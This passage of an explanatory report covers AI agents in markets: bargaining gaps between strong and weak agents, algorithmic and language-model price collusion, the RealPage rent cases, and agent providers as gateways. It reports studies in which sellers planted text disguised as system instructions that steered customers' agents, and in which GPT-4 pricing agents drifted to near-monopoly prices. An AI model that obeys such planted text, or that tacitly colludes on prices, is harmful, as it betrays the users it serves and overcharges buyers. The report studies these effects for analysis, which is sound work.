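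Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, weak buyers facing stronger sellers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers facing stronger buyers took in 7% to 14% less. The comparison covers only the 39 negotiations that every pair completed. Their average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property probably has the most influence on these percentages.

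Liang and Xu found the same asymmetry, though it was smaller. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 raised a seller's share of the surplus by 7 or 14 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model, and raised a buyer's share by 3 or 10 points. In Project Deal the two effects were nearly equal, at $2.68 and $2.45. If the pattern holds, small sellers with cheap agents have the most to lose, including the clinics, which sell their services to the insurer.

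Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers agreed to pay more than the list price. Agents with more to spend also bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases.

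Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but that would not necessarily close the gap between strong and weak agents. In the part of *TERMS-Bench* (2026) that uses real product data, none of the eleven models agreed to a deal when no price could suit both sides, yet the differences between models were larger than in negotiations over invented goods.

### Losses that people do not notice

After Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

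Participants could compare their results from all four markets, and those who had Haiku showed no sign of feeling cheated. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 52 people finished the survey, too few to rule out a modest difference in how they felt. They may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

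A hypothetical company sells a million used items a year for about $20 each, using a strong agent to bargain with customers who have weak ones. If customers pay $2.45 more per item than they would with a strong agent, about 12% of the average price, the company gains $2.45 million a year on sales of about $20 million. If the better agent costs an extra five cents per negotiation, the company spends $50,000 more a year. A customer who buys ten items loses $24.50.

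With the 2% loss Zhu and colleagues measured for weak buyers, the company would gain $400,000, still eight times the cost. The gain repeats with every deal, like the insurer's savings on its clinics. These figures depend on experimental results carrying over to a real business and on rivals not winning the customers with lower prices. Rivals might not undercut the company if all the sellers' agents learn to keep prices high.

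Markets usually correct bad deals because customers complain, write poor reviews or go elsewhere. To do that here, they would need to know what a better agent would have got them, but they see only the price they paid. Anthropic needed hundreds of deals, with the same goods on sale in several markets, to detect the difference. The company in the example could run a similar test on its own sales, but a customer who makes ten purchases a year has too few to compare.

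Customers who cannot tell that their agent bargains badly have little reason to pay for a better one. Its provider then has little reason to improve its bargaining, and may do better by making it pleasant to use. Economists use the term "credence goods" for services whose quality customers cannot judge even after using them, such as car repairs. An outsider such as a consumer magazine could help by sending different agents to buy the same goods and publishing the results. Anthropic warns only that people on the losing end might not realise it. That their ignorance would let the losses persist is an inference, which none of these experiments tested.

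### Equal agents on both sides

If customers had agents as good as the company's, the company should lose its advantage. The mixed-market prices that dgallitelli reports from the appendix largely support this.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |

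Two Haiku agents agreed on nearly the same average price as two Opus agents. The gap is even smaller in the like-for-like estimates, where a Haiku seller lowers the price by $2.68 and a Haiku buyer raises it by $2.45. The price with Haiku on both sides should therefore be 23 cents lower than with Opus on both sides.

Pairs of Haiku agents closed fewer than half as many deals as pairs of Opus agents, even though each person was equally likely to get either model. Opus agents may have reached the best goods first. Anthropic did not run a market with only Haiku agents, so it is hard to know whether people who all had weak agents would miss out on trades that stronger agents would have made.

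Even identical agents can divide the surplus unequally. When Liang and Xu had identical agents bargain with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Between two copies of Qwen3-Max, the buyer got 91%. The order of the providers stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, and when delay carried no penalty. If everyone in a market relied on the same provider, its model could therefore favour all buyers or all sellers, perhaps without the provider intending it.

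Even if everyone can get an equally capable agent, other sources of bargaining power remain. The insurer can wait months to sign a contract, while a clinic has to pay its staff at the end of the month. In Liang and Xu's theoretical benchmark, an impatient seller (discount factor 0.4) facing a patient buyer (0.9) gets about 9% of the surplus. In their experiments such sellers got about 29%, because the models moved the split closer to even. Shah and colleagues likewise found that their small models mostly ignored which side had more time or better alternatives. So today's agents may give a desperate clinic a better deal than theory predicts, but an insurer could train its agents to exploit its stronger position.

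## Prices set by agents for competing sellers

A seller that charges too much usually loses customers to a cheaper rival. Buyers lose this protection when the rivals' prices rise too, which pricing agents can cause in two ways. If every seller runs its own agent, the agents can learn to respond to a price cut with their own, so that none of them gains by cutting. Many sellers can also get their prices, or the data behind them, from the same supplier. Neither requires many agents, since two competing agents or one program that advises every seller may be enough.

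### How separate agents learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simple programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sets the price of one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period both choose a price at the same moment from a list of 15. Buyers then take one of the two products or neither, and the share who buy from firm 1 is

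e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The same game then repeats. The programs do not know this formula, cannot communicate and have no instruction to collude.

They use Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program remembers only the two prices of the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation it keeps an estimate of how much each of the 15 prices would earn in the long run, which makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After every period it updates the one number it has just tested:

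new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the weight on the future δ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 6.0, the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate in the new situation is 6.4, the new estimate is 6.06. The programs pick prices at random at first, but over time they increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate. A session ends when neither program's choices have changed for 100,000 periods.

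Calvano and colleagues measured the result with an index they call the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both. The competitive price here is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilt the market and put the competitive price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price at about 1.925. With 1,000 potential buyers, the demand formula gives each firm a profit of 223 under competition and 337 under monopoly. The average profit gain in the main experiment was 0.849, which means each firm earned about 320, since (320 − 223)/(337 − 223) is roughly 0.85. That is about 44% more than under competition.

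Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly and missed a chance to undercut. They took the trained programs and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. Both prices usually returned to their earlier level over five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm forced to cut its price lost more in later profits than it gained immediately.

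Programs charged much less when they could not punish a price cut or when punishment mattered little to their expected profits. Those with no memory of past prices charged nearly competitive prices. When the discount factor δ fell to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and rounding to the 15 prices on the list could by itself account for about 12%.

### Punishment or habit

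Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices. The average price was 1.775, about a fifth above the competitive price. The demand formula puts the profit gain at about 0.86. Their forced price cuts produced the same fall and recovery.

They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the opposite of cheating. The rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as a robust return to cooperation.

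A single price cut did not raise profit in 92% of the pairs. But the best possible plan against each trained rival, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated and which could involve more than one cut, earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy. In five further pairs trained for longer, the average gain was still 10.4%. This suggests that high prices last because neither program tries the plan that would end them, and that punishment deters only single price cuts.

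Researchers earlier disagreed about how the programs' learning method affects collusion. A program that updates its estimates for every price it could have charged, not just the one it did charge, learns sooner that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that such updating prevents collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that programs do learn to collude when they update one price at a time and explore at random. More experimentation also seems to help buyers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of this research, reports that Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep trying enough random prices. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices persist among any number of Q-learning firms, and a minimum probability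 that such prices emerge.

A buyer pays the same whether punishment or habit keeps the price at 1.775, but the difference may matter a good deal to a court. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a system of rewards and punishments, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against using it for every high price an algorithm sets.

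### Pricing agents built on language models

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge, so training them is slow. Language models already have general knowledge of business and don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

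Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profitability led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Neither text would look suspicious to a regulator. When questioned, the agents that set the higher prices also answered correctly that undercutting increases sales.

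Part of the explanation seems to be that the agents avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of each run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This test is better evidence than the sentence counts, but mentions of price wars were so rare that there could be other causes too.

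The main runs date from the winter of 2023–24, when GPT-4 was the best model in the researchers' preliminary test. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2, for unequal demand, and for firms that use different pricing agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more to gain from an immediate price cut. Buyers may therefore pay less when some sellers need cash quickly.

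Agents can also avoid competing on price by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents did this when they sold several goods and chose how much of each to supply.

### Doubts about ordinary markets

In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a period. Calvano and colleagues respond that profits start to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. However, such training transfers poorly. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, though it recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off, and the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the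 way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Prices may therefore fall temporarily when a firm retrains or replaces its pricing program. Slow learning is less of a problem for language-model agents, which reached high prices within 300 periods.

The simulated market is also very simple. More sellers make high prices harder to sustain, and in Calvano and colleagues' tests the profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Large random swings in demand reduced it to 70%. These figures are still high, but each test changed only one feature, and real markets differ from the model in many ways at once. The simulated sellers also choose from a list of 15 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.24 with 100. Reviewers have added that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning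 to set prices. Firms do now use generative AI to set them, and Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Their use of these tools does not mean that their prices are too high.

High prices should also attract new sellers. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of cases. None of their other variations hindered collusion as much. But their entrant learned in the same way as the existing firms. A rival that had better software, or was determined to win customers with low prices, could disrupt collusion more. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. How much new sellers limit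 collusion depends on the market, since opening an online shop is much easier than building a petrol station or a block of flats.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. AI pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. Its developers say that most users let it run without human intervention (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

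In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, changed when fuel stations adopted pricing software. No list of adopters exists, so they looked for sudden changes in stations' behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as a user if it showed at least two such changes within four weeks. About 20% of stations did, most of them from the summer of 2017.

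Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise or support new software for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Stations with no competitor should also have gained if the software had merely become better at predicting demand, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened.

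Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in a draft that when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing programs, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, but only after about a year. The delay would fit programs that need time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, while their response to price rises did not change. The average effect across all stations was 9% in this draft, which identified users of the programs by somewhat different signs. The average is therefore sensitive to the method, while the estimate for small markets where every station adopted hardly changed.

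The study only infers which stations used the software, and it cannot tell whether neighbouring stations bought it from the same company. If they did, the supplier may have coordinated their prices without the stations' programs having to learn anything about one another. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of the software.

### One supplier for many landlords

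A supplier shared by competing sellers can bring about high prices more directly. If one company set both prices in Calvano and colleagues' market to maximise the firms' joint profit, it would choose 1.925, with no need for learning or punishment. A supplier that leaves the decision to its customers can still weaken competition by showing each of them what the others privately charge. Lawyers use the term "hub-and-spoke" for arrangements in which competitors coordinate through a third party without talking to each other.

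Renters and governments in the United States have accused RealPage, a Texas software company, of using confidential rents and occupancy figures from competing landlords to recommend what each should charge. Its programs recommend a rent for each available flat every day. They are not agents in the full sense, because landlords can ignore the recommendation. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

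RealPage denies that it raised rents. Its lawyer argues that the confidential data included rents that were typically lower than advertised ones, so using the data led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. This is plausible for a single landlord who would otherwise copy advertised prices, but the argument is weaker if the same data make every landlord confident that the others are not cutting their rents.

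In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle with the Department of Justice. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (The MortgagePoint, *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm*, 2025). The settlement bars RealPage from using current confidential data to recommend rents and requires any confidential data used to train its software to be at least a year old. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). North Carolina is still pursuing its own case.

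Renters have also sued the landlords. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers, who deny wrongdoing, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The payments take account of estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500 a month, that would be $360 to $2,340 a year. About $222 million remains after lawyers' fees and other costs, so a million successful claimants would get about $220 each on average, for up to seven years of rent. Millions of people qualify, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and the renters' claims against it continue. No court has yet decided whether the software raised rents unlawfully.

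In October 2025 the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software, The MortgagePoint reports, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have passed ordinances against it. Rules about shared software or data can stop a supplier from coordinating its customers' rents, but they do little about landlords who each use a separate agent to set rents from public prices, since there is no shared supplier or confidential data to regulate.

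### What buyers can find out, and who gains

Drivers who pay 3 cents too much per litre see only the price they are charged, as do customers whose agents bargain badly. To estimate the overcharge, Assad and colleagues needed three years of prices from every station in Germany. Comparing prices does not help when all the local stations are expensive, even if a shopping agent finds the cheapest one. Sellers also have a reason to keep their methods secret. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to publish any information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat it as communication with competitors.

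Buyers who suspect that pricing agents have raised prices have little legal basis for a complaint. Clark and Ershov explain, in an article with the same title as their petrol study, that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result. Courts look for communication between competitors, and there is none when each firm's agent works separately. The renters had a better starting point because their landlords shared a supplier, whose licences show which buildings used the software.

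Competition authorities can demand a firm's pricing program and test how it responds to price cuts, which nobody could do with a human manager's intentions. Clark and Ershov suggest prohibiting any rule in the code that makes collusion likely. A language model contains no such readable rule, so an authority would have to judge it by its behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results are a reason to test it against unfamiliar competitors as well, and to check whether it also "punishes" price rises.

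Most of the gain from high prices goes to sellers, though not necessarily to the strongest ones. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm lower costs, the less efficient firm took a disproportionate share of the extra profit. Sellers without the software may also benefit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites Brown and MacKay's finding that all sellers' prices rise when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. Pricing agents can therefore increase sellers' power over buyers while barely changing the balance among sellers, or even while protecting the weaker ones.

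A company that supplies pricing software to competing landlords earns its share by selling licences, which are worth more to the landlords if the software raises their income. It also gets more data with each landlord that signs up, so its recommendations may improve as it covers more of the market. The settlements measure only what renters paid, so they don't make clear how much RealPage itself gained from any overcharge.

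## Companies that supply the agents people buy through

RealPage supplies software to sellers, but a company can gain a similar position by supplying agents to buyers. If millions of people shop through one company's agents, that company affects what they see and buy, and sellers have to deal with the company to reach those shoppers.

### From assistant to gateway

Suppose the patient wants to leave the insurer and asks a personal agent about other health policies. At first the agent only answers questions, and the patient still reads the insurers' websites. Over the next few months the agent learns that the patient wants low monthly payments, a particular hospital and few forms. The patient then gives it access to an email and a bank account so it can find old bills and pay new ones. Soon the agent describes the policies itself, and the patient stops visiting the insurers' websites. There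 may be 60 policies on sale, but the patient considers only the three the agent presents, or lets it choose one.

The agent has then become a gateway, a service that buyers must go through to reach sellers and whose owner can set terms for both. Search engines and app stores are older examples. But a search engine usually shows a page of links and leaves the user to compare them, while an agent can make the comparison and show only the result.

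Sellers also learn less about their customers. *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion on AI agents from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, explains that shops learn what people want by watching how they browse. If an agent does the browsing, its provider gets this knowledge instead.

When the authority published its opinion in July 2026, consumer agents in France could recommend products but not complete a purchase. They accounted for less than 5% of visits to online shops, though some companies told the authority that this share could approach 25% by 2030. Many shoppers are reluctant to let an agent make the final decision. In a survey by Fevad, the French e-commerce federation, 57% said that wanting to keep full control was an obstacle.

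### Charging sellers for access

A provider could list one policy first because its insurer pays the highest commission. It could sell insurance itself and recommend its own policy, or refuse to list a competitor's. It could use the medical bills in the patient's email to work out how much the patient is willing to pay. The Autorité de la concurrence discusses favouritism, exclusion and paid influence mainly as risks, and does not claim to have found them in today's agents.

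A provider can charge sellers more when they have no other way to reach the same people. If an insurer earns £100 from each new customer and some people consult only agent A, A's provider can charge almost £100 for each of them who signs up, because the insurer would otherwise earn nothing from them. If those people also consult agent B, whose provider charges £20, the insurer has little reason to pay A's provider much more than £20.

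Economists call the first situation a competitive bottleneck. A and B may compete hard for users by offering free services and better answers, yet still charge sellers heavily for access to the people who use only one of them. A provider can therefore control sellers' access to buyers even with a modest market share, but a very popular agent has little power over sellers if its users regularly consult others.

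Advertising already gives providers a way to charge sellers. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. The price of a thousand views fell from $60 to $25 by April, according to the French opinion. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, abandoned its own ad tests for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic says it wants to keep Claude free of ads.

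OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and another provider told the authority the same about its own agent. The authority made no similar finding about other commercial partnerships. It also reports tests of a format in which clicking on an ad starts a chat with the advertiser. Users could mistake that chat for more advice from the agent.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), use the term "platform agents" for agents that platform companies control and that serve the companies' business interests. They expect the first successful agents to be platform agents, because people like the convenience of an agent from a company they already know and because large platforms can buy up or obstruct newcomers. Kapoor and colleagues predict more surveillance, tighter control over users' attention and a larger cut of each transaction for the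 platforms.

In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should either make agents work for their users or ensure that users know when an agent works for a corporation. The institute is an American advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies. Telling the patient that the agent works for a corporation would help less than making it work for the patient, because a patient who knows about the commissions still sees only three of the 60 policies.

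### What makes an agent choose a seller

A gateway's owner may not need to rig its recommendations if agents respond strongly to something else the owner controls, such as the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, where agents acted for both customers and businesses.

In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned them, received their offers and paid for one. Bansal and colleagues calculated the customer's gain as

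V × F − P,

where P is the price paid and V is twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable order at $18 gives the customer a gain of $22. The same order from a restaurant without the live music that the customer asked for gives a loss of $18.

When the search tool supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, customers' total gains fell as the number of results rose from 3 to 100. They fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. A good shortlist can therefore help customers a great deal, and this gives the company that draws it up power over sellers.

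The order of offers mattered even more. Agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some tests. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

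A business here may gain more from replying faster than from offering a better price. A gateway's owner could exploit this by delivering a favoured seller's offer slightly sooner, although Bansal and colleagues did not test this. Position in the search results had much less effect on the stronger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose about equally among three identical businesses, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the third one 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

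Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, which included fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about rivals, and text disguised as system instructions telling the customer's agent to choose that business. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable to several of these tricks, and often made all of their payments to the business that used fake instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the tricks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but a restaurant that used the strongest fake instructions received an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments.

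In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had agents shop on a mock website and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Position strongly affected what the agents bought, but different models favoured different parts of the page. Agents were more likely to buy a product with the platform's endorsement and less likely to buy one marked as sponsored. A platform can therefore steer agents with its endorsements, but may not be able to do so with paid ads. Sellers could also win sales by slightly rewriting their product descriptions to suit the agents.

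Newer models seem better at resisting tricks, but it is less clear that they compare offers more carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models in *Magentic Marketplace*, resisted manipulation best but also had one of the strongest preferences for the first offer. In a later version of their study, Allouah and colleagues found that agents had improved at simple purchases with one clearly best product, but a product's position still strongly affected their choices. Updating a model could also shift sales sharply from some products to others. The newest models in *Magentic Marketplace* date from 2025 and already have successors, so its exact percentages may no longer hold.

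### What the 84% figure measures

According to the French opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide AI agent sector in May 2026. The figure comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower, whose estimates Gizmodo gives as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, a total of 84.4%. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) describes these as shares of monthly users of AI assistants. The 84% therefore includes people who only ask for recipes or help with homework, and does not measure the share of purchases that agents make or influence.

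Sensor Tower's shares are rough even as a count of users. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* puts ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users. The shares would then give Gemini about 660 million, but Google claimed more than 900 million in May. The two companies probably count different products or define a user differently. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini may also count towards both shares.

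The market still looks concentrated. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of all the market shares, in percent, and these three alone give about 3,030. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. However, the shares are changing quickly. ChatGPT's share has fallen below half for the first time, and Google says Gemini's monthly users more than doubled in a year, from 400 million.

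Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, argues that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. The phrase "same gatekeepers" fits Google well but OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since neither owned a large consumer platform before launching its assistant, and together they have about 57% of users by Sensor Tower's count. But the growth of Google's Gemini suggests an established platform can catch up quickly.

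### Agents that come with other products

Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use. It has also added Gemini to its search engine in many countries. Microsoft has built Copilot into Windows, Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Meta offers its assistant in WhatsApp, which has about 3 billion users, and Amazon offers one in its online store.

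These companies reach people who weren't looking for an agent. They can use what those people ask and click on to improve their agents, which may attract more use. Their agents also tend to have better access to documents, calendars and messages. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that an outside agent may connect to the same office software without getting the same depth of access or ease of use. Many users benefit from this integration, because an agent that can already read their calendar saves them work. But competition suffers if the software's owner keeps that access from rivals that could use it equally well.

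The owner of a messaging service can affect which assistants people use there. In June 2026 the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta to preserve rival assistants' access to WhatsApp, and ChatGPT returned to the service in July, according to Clubic. Agreements with platforms do not always solve the problem. Apple agreed in 2024 to integrate ChatGPT into Siri, but OpenAI was disappointed by how little exposure Apple gave it, according to press reports cited in the French opinion. Shops can also block outside agents.

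### The cost of leaving

After a year, a patient's agent has a record of which hospital the patient prefers, which bills are still open and what the old insurer refused to pay. A new agent would have to collect this information again. Such switching costs create lock-in when they keep people with a supplier they would otherwise leave. Companies that switch must also retrain staff, reconnect their software and obtain new security approvals, and some have contracts that run for several years.

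Anthropic and Google now offer tools for importing another agent's memories. The user pastes a prepared request into the old agent, which writes down what it has learned, and then copies the answer into the new one. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that the old agent's provider could block such requests. The tools also work better for switching once than for regularly using two agents, whose memories would soon differ. The patient would still have to set up access to the bank account and email again, because the tools transfer only notes.

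Many people and companies already use several agents, partly because the basic versions are free. This weakens lock-in and, by the logic of competitive bottlenecks, limits what providers can charge sellers. But giving two agents access to a bank account and keeping both up to date takes much more trust and effort than asking two chatbots the same question. So people who chat with several agents today may well let only one buy things for them.

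### Why one company may not take over

A new supplier of agents does not have to train its own model. Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models from various companies, and Google's Model Garden offers more than 200. Amazon and Apple use other companies' models in some of their own products. The leading models now perform fairly similarly, so a provider that treats its users badly could face a competitor whose model is nearly as good.

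Agents also lack the direct network effects that helped social media companies grow. A social network is almost worthless to someone whose friends don't use it, but ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to someone just because a friend uses it. Agents do have weaker, indirect network effects, because a popular agent attracts more software developers and sellers. OpenAI and Anthropic won many users without owning a phone operating system or an office suite, although OpenAI had the advantage of being first.

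In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found many new suppliers of the underlying models, steep falls in price for a given level of capability, and frequent changes in which models customers used most. This is good evidence against lasting control by one model supplier. It applies less to personal agents, because a software developer can often switch models by changing a few settings, while the patient would have to move a year of memories and permissions.

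OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, runs on the user's own computer and lets the user replace the model while keeping the agent's memory and connections to other services. Lock-in therefore results partly from how companies design their agents. But OpenClaw takes some technical skill to set up safely, and an agent with broad access to a computer can do a lot of damage if someone tricks it. Users also have to rent a model from a supplier unless they run one themselves.

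The supplier of an agent's underlying model can raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it. A commentary from Brookings, an American think tank, warns that companies that build on other firms' models often compete with those firms, and proposes laws requiring suppliers to treat them neutrally. Governments can also interrupt supply. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A company with several suppliers can cope better with such an interruption, though it may have to retest and adjust its agent.

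Agents can remain expensive to run even as model prices fall. The French opinion cites research suggesting that agentic tasks can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that having an agent coordinate a complex task costs an average of $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a simple answer in 2023. At that price, a newcomer with 10 million users would spend $1.44 billion a year to perform ten such tasks a month for each of them. It would need large subscription revenues, patient investors or money from sellers, while Google and Microsoft can pay for their agents with profits from their other businesses.

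### How to tell whether the market has tipped

A market has tipped when the leading supplier, or a few suppliers with their own captive users, can keep their position even against a better or cheaper rival. The 84% figure isn't enough to tell whether this has happened, because three companies may have most of the users and still lose them quickly. ChatGPT's falling share suggests that the market had not tipped to a single company by mid-2026. Agents send few visits to French shops, which suggests that sellers there could still manage without agents.

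Better evidence would come from what users do when their agent gets worse. If few users left after a provider showed twice as many ads or raised its subscription price, even though a similar agent was available, they would probably be locked in. Competition authorities could also randomly assign different default agents to new phones. If most people kept the agent they were given, even when independent tests rated another one higher, preinstallation would explain much of the leaders' success.

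Sellers depend most on an agent provider when they can reach a large share of their customers only through its agent. The provider could then raise its commission from, say, 5% to 10% of each sale and lose hardly any sellers. To measure that share, surveys would have to ask which agents people let spend their money, because figures on chatbot use probably overstate how readily people would buy through a second agent. A single commission increase might only reflect higher costs, such as the price of computing. But if a provider repeatedly raised its commission by much more than its costs rose, and sellers stayed even when newcomers offered lower fees, that would be strong evidence that sellers could not avoid going through it.

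## How agents filter and flood information

An agent that narrows 60 insurance policies to three for a patient can filter the patient's news in the same way. Suppose a regulator proposes requiring health insurers to decide every appeal within 30 days. The patient asks an agent what the rule would change and reads its answer. Meanwhile, the insurers' agents argue against the rule online, write to the regulator and record which arguments get a response.

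### One answer instead of ten links

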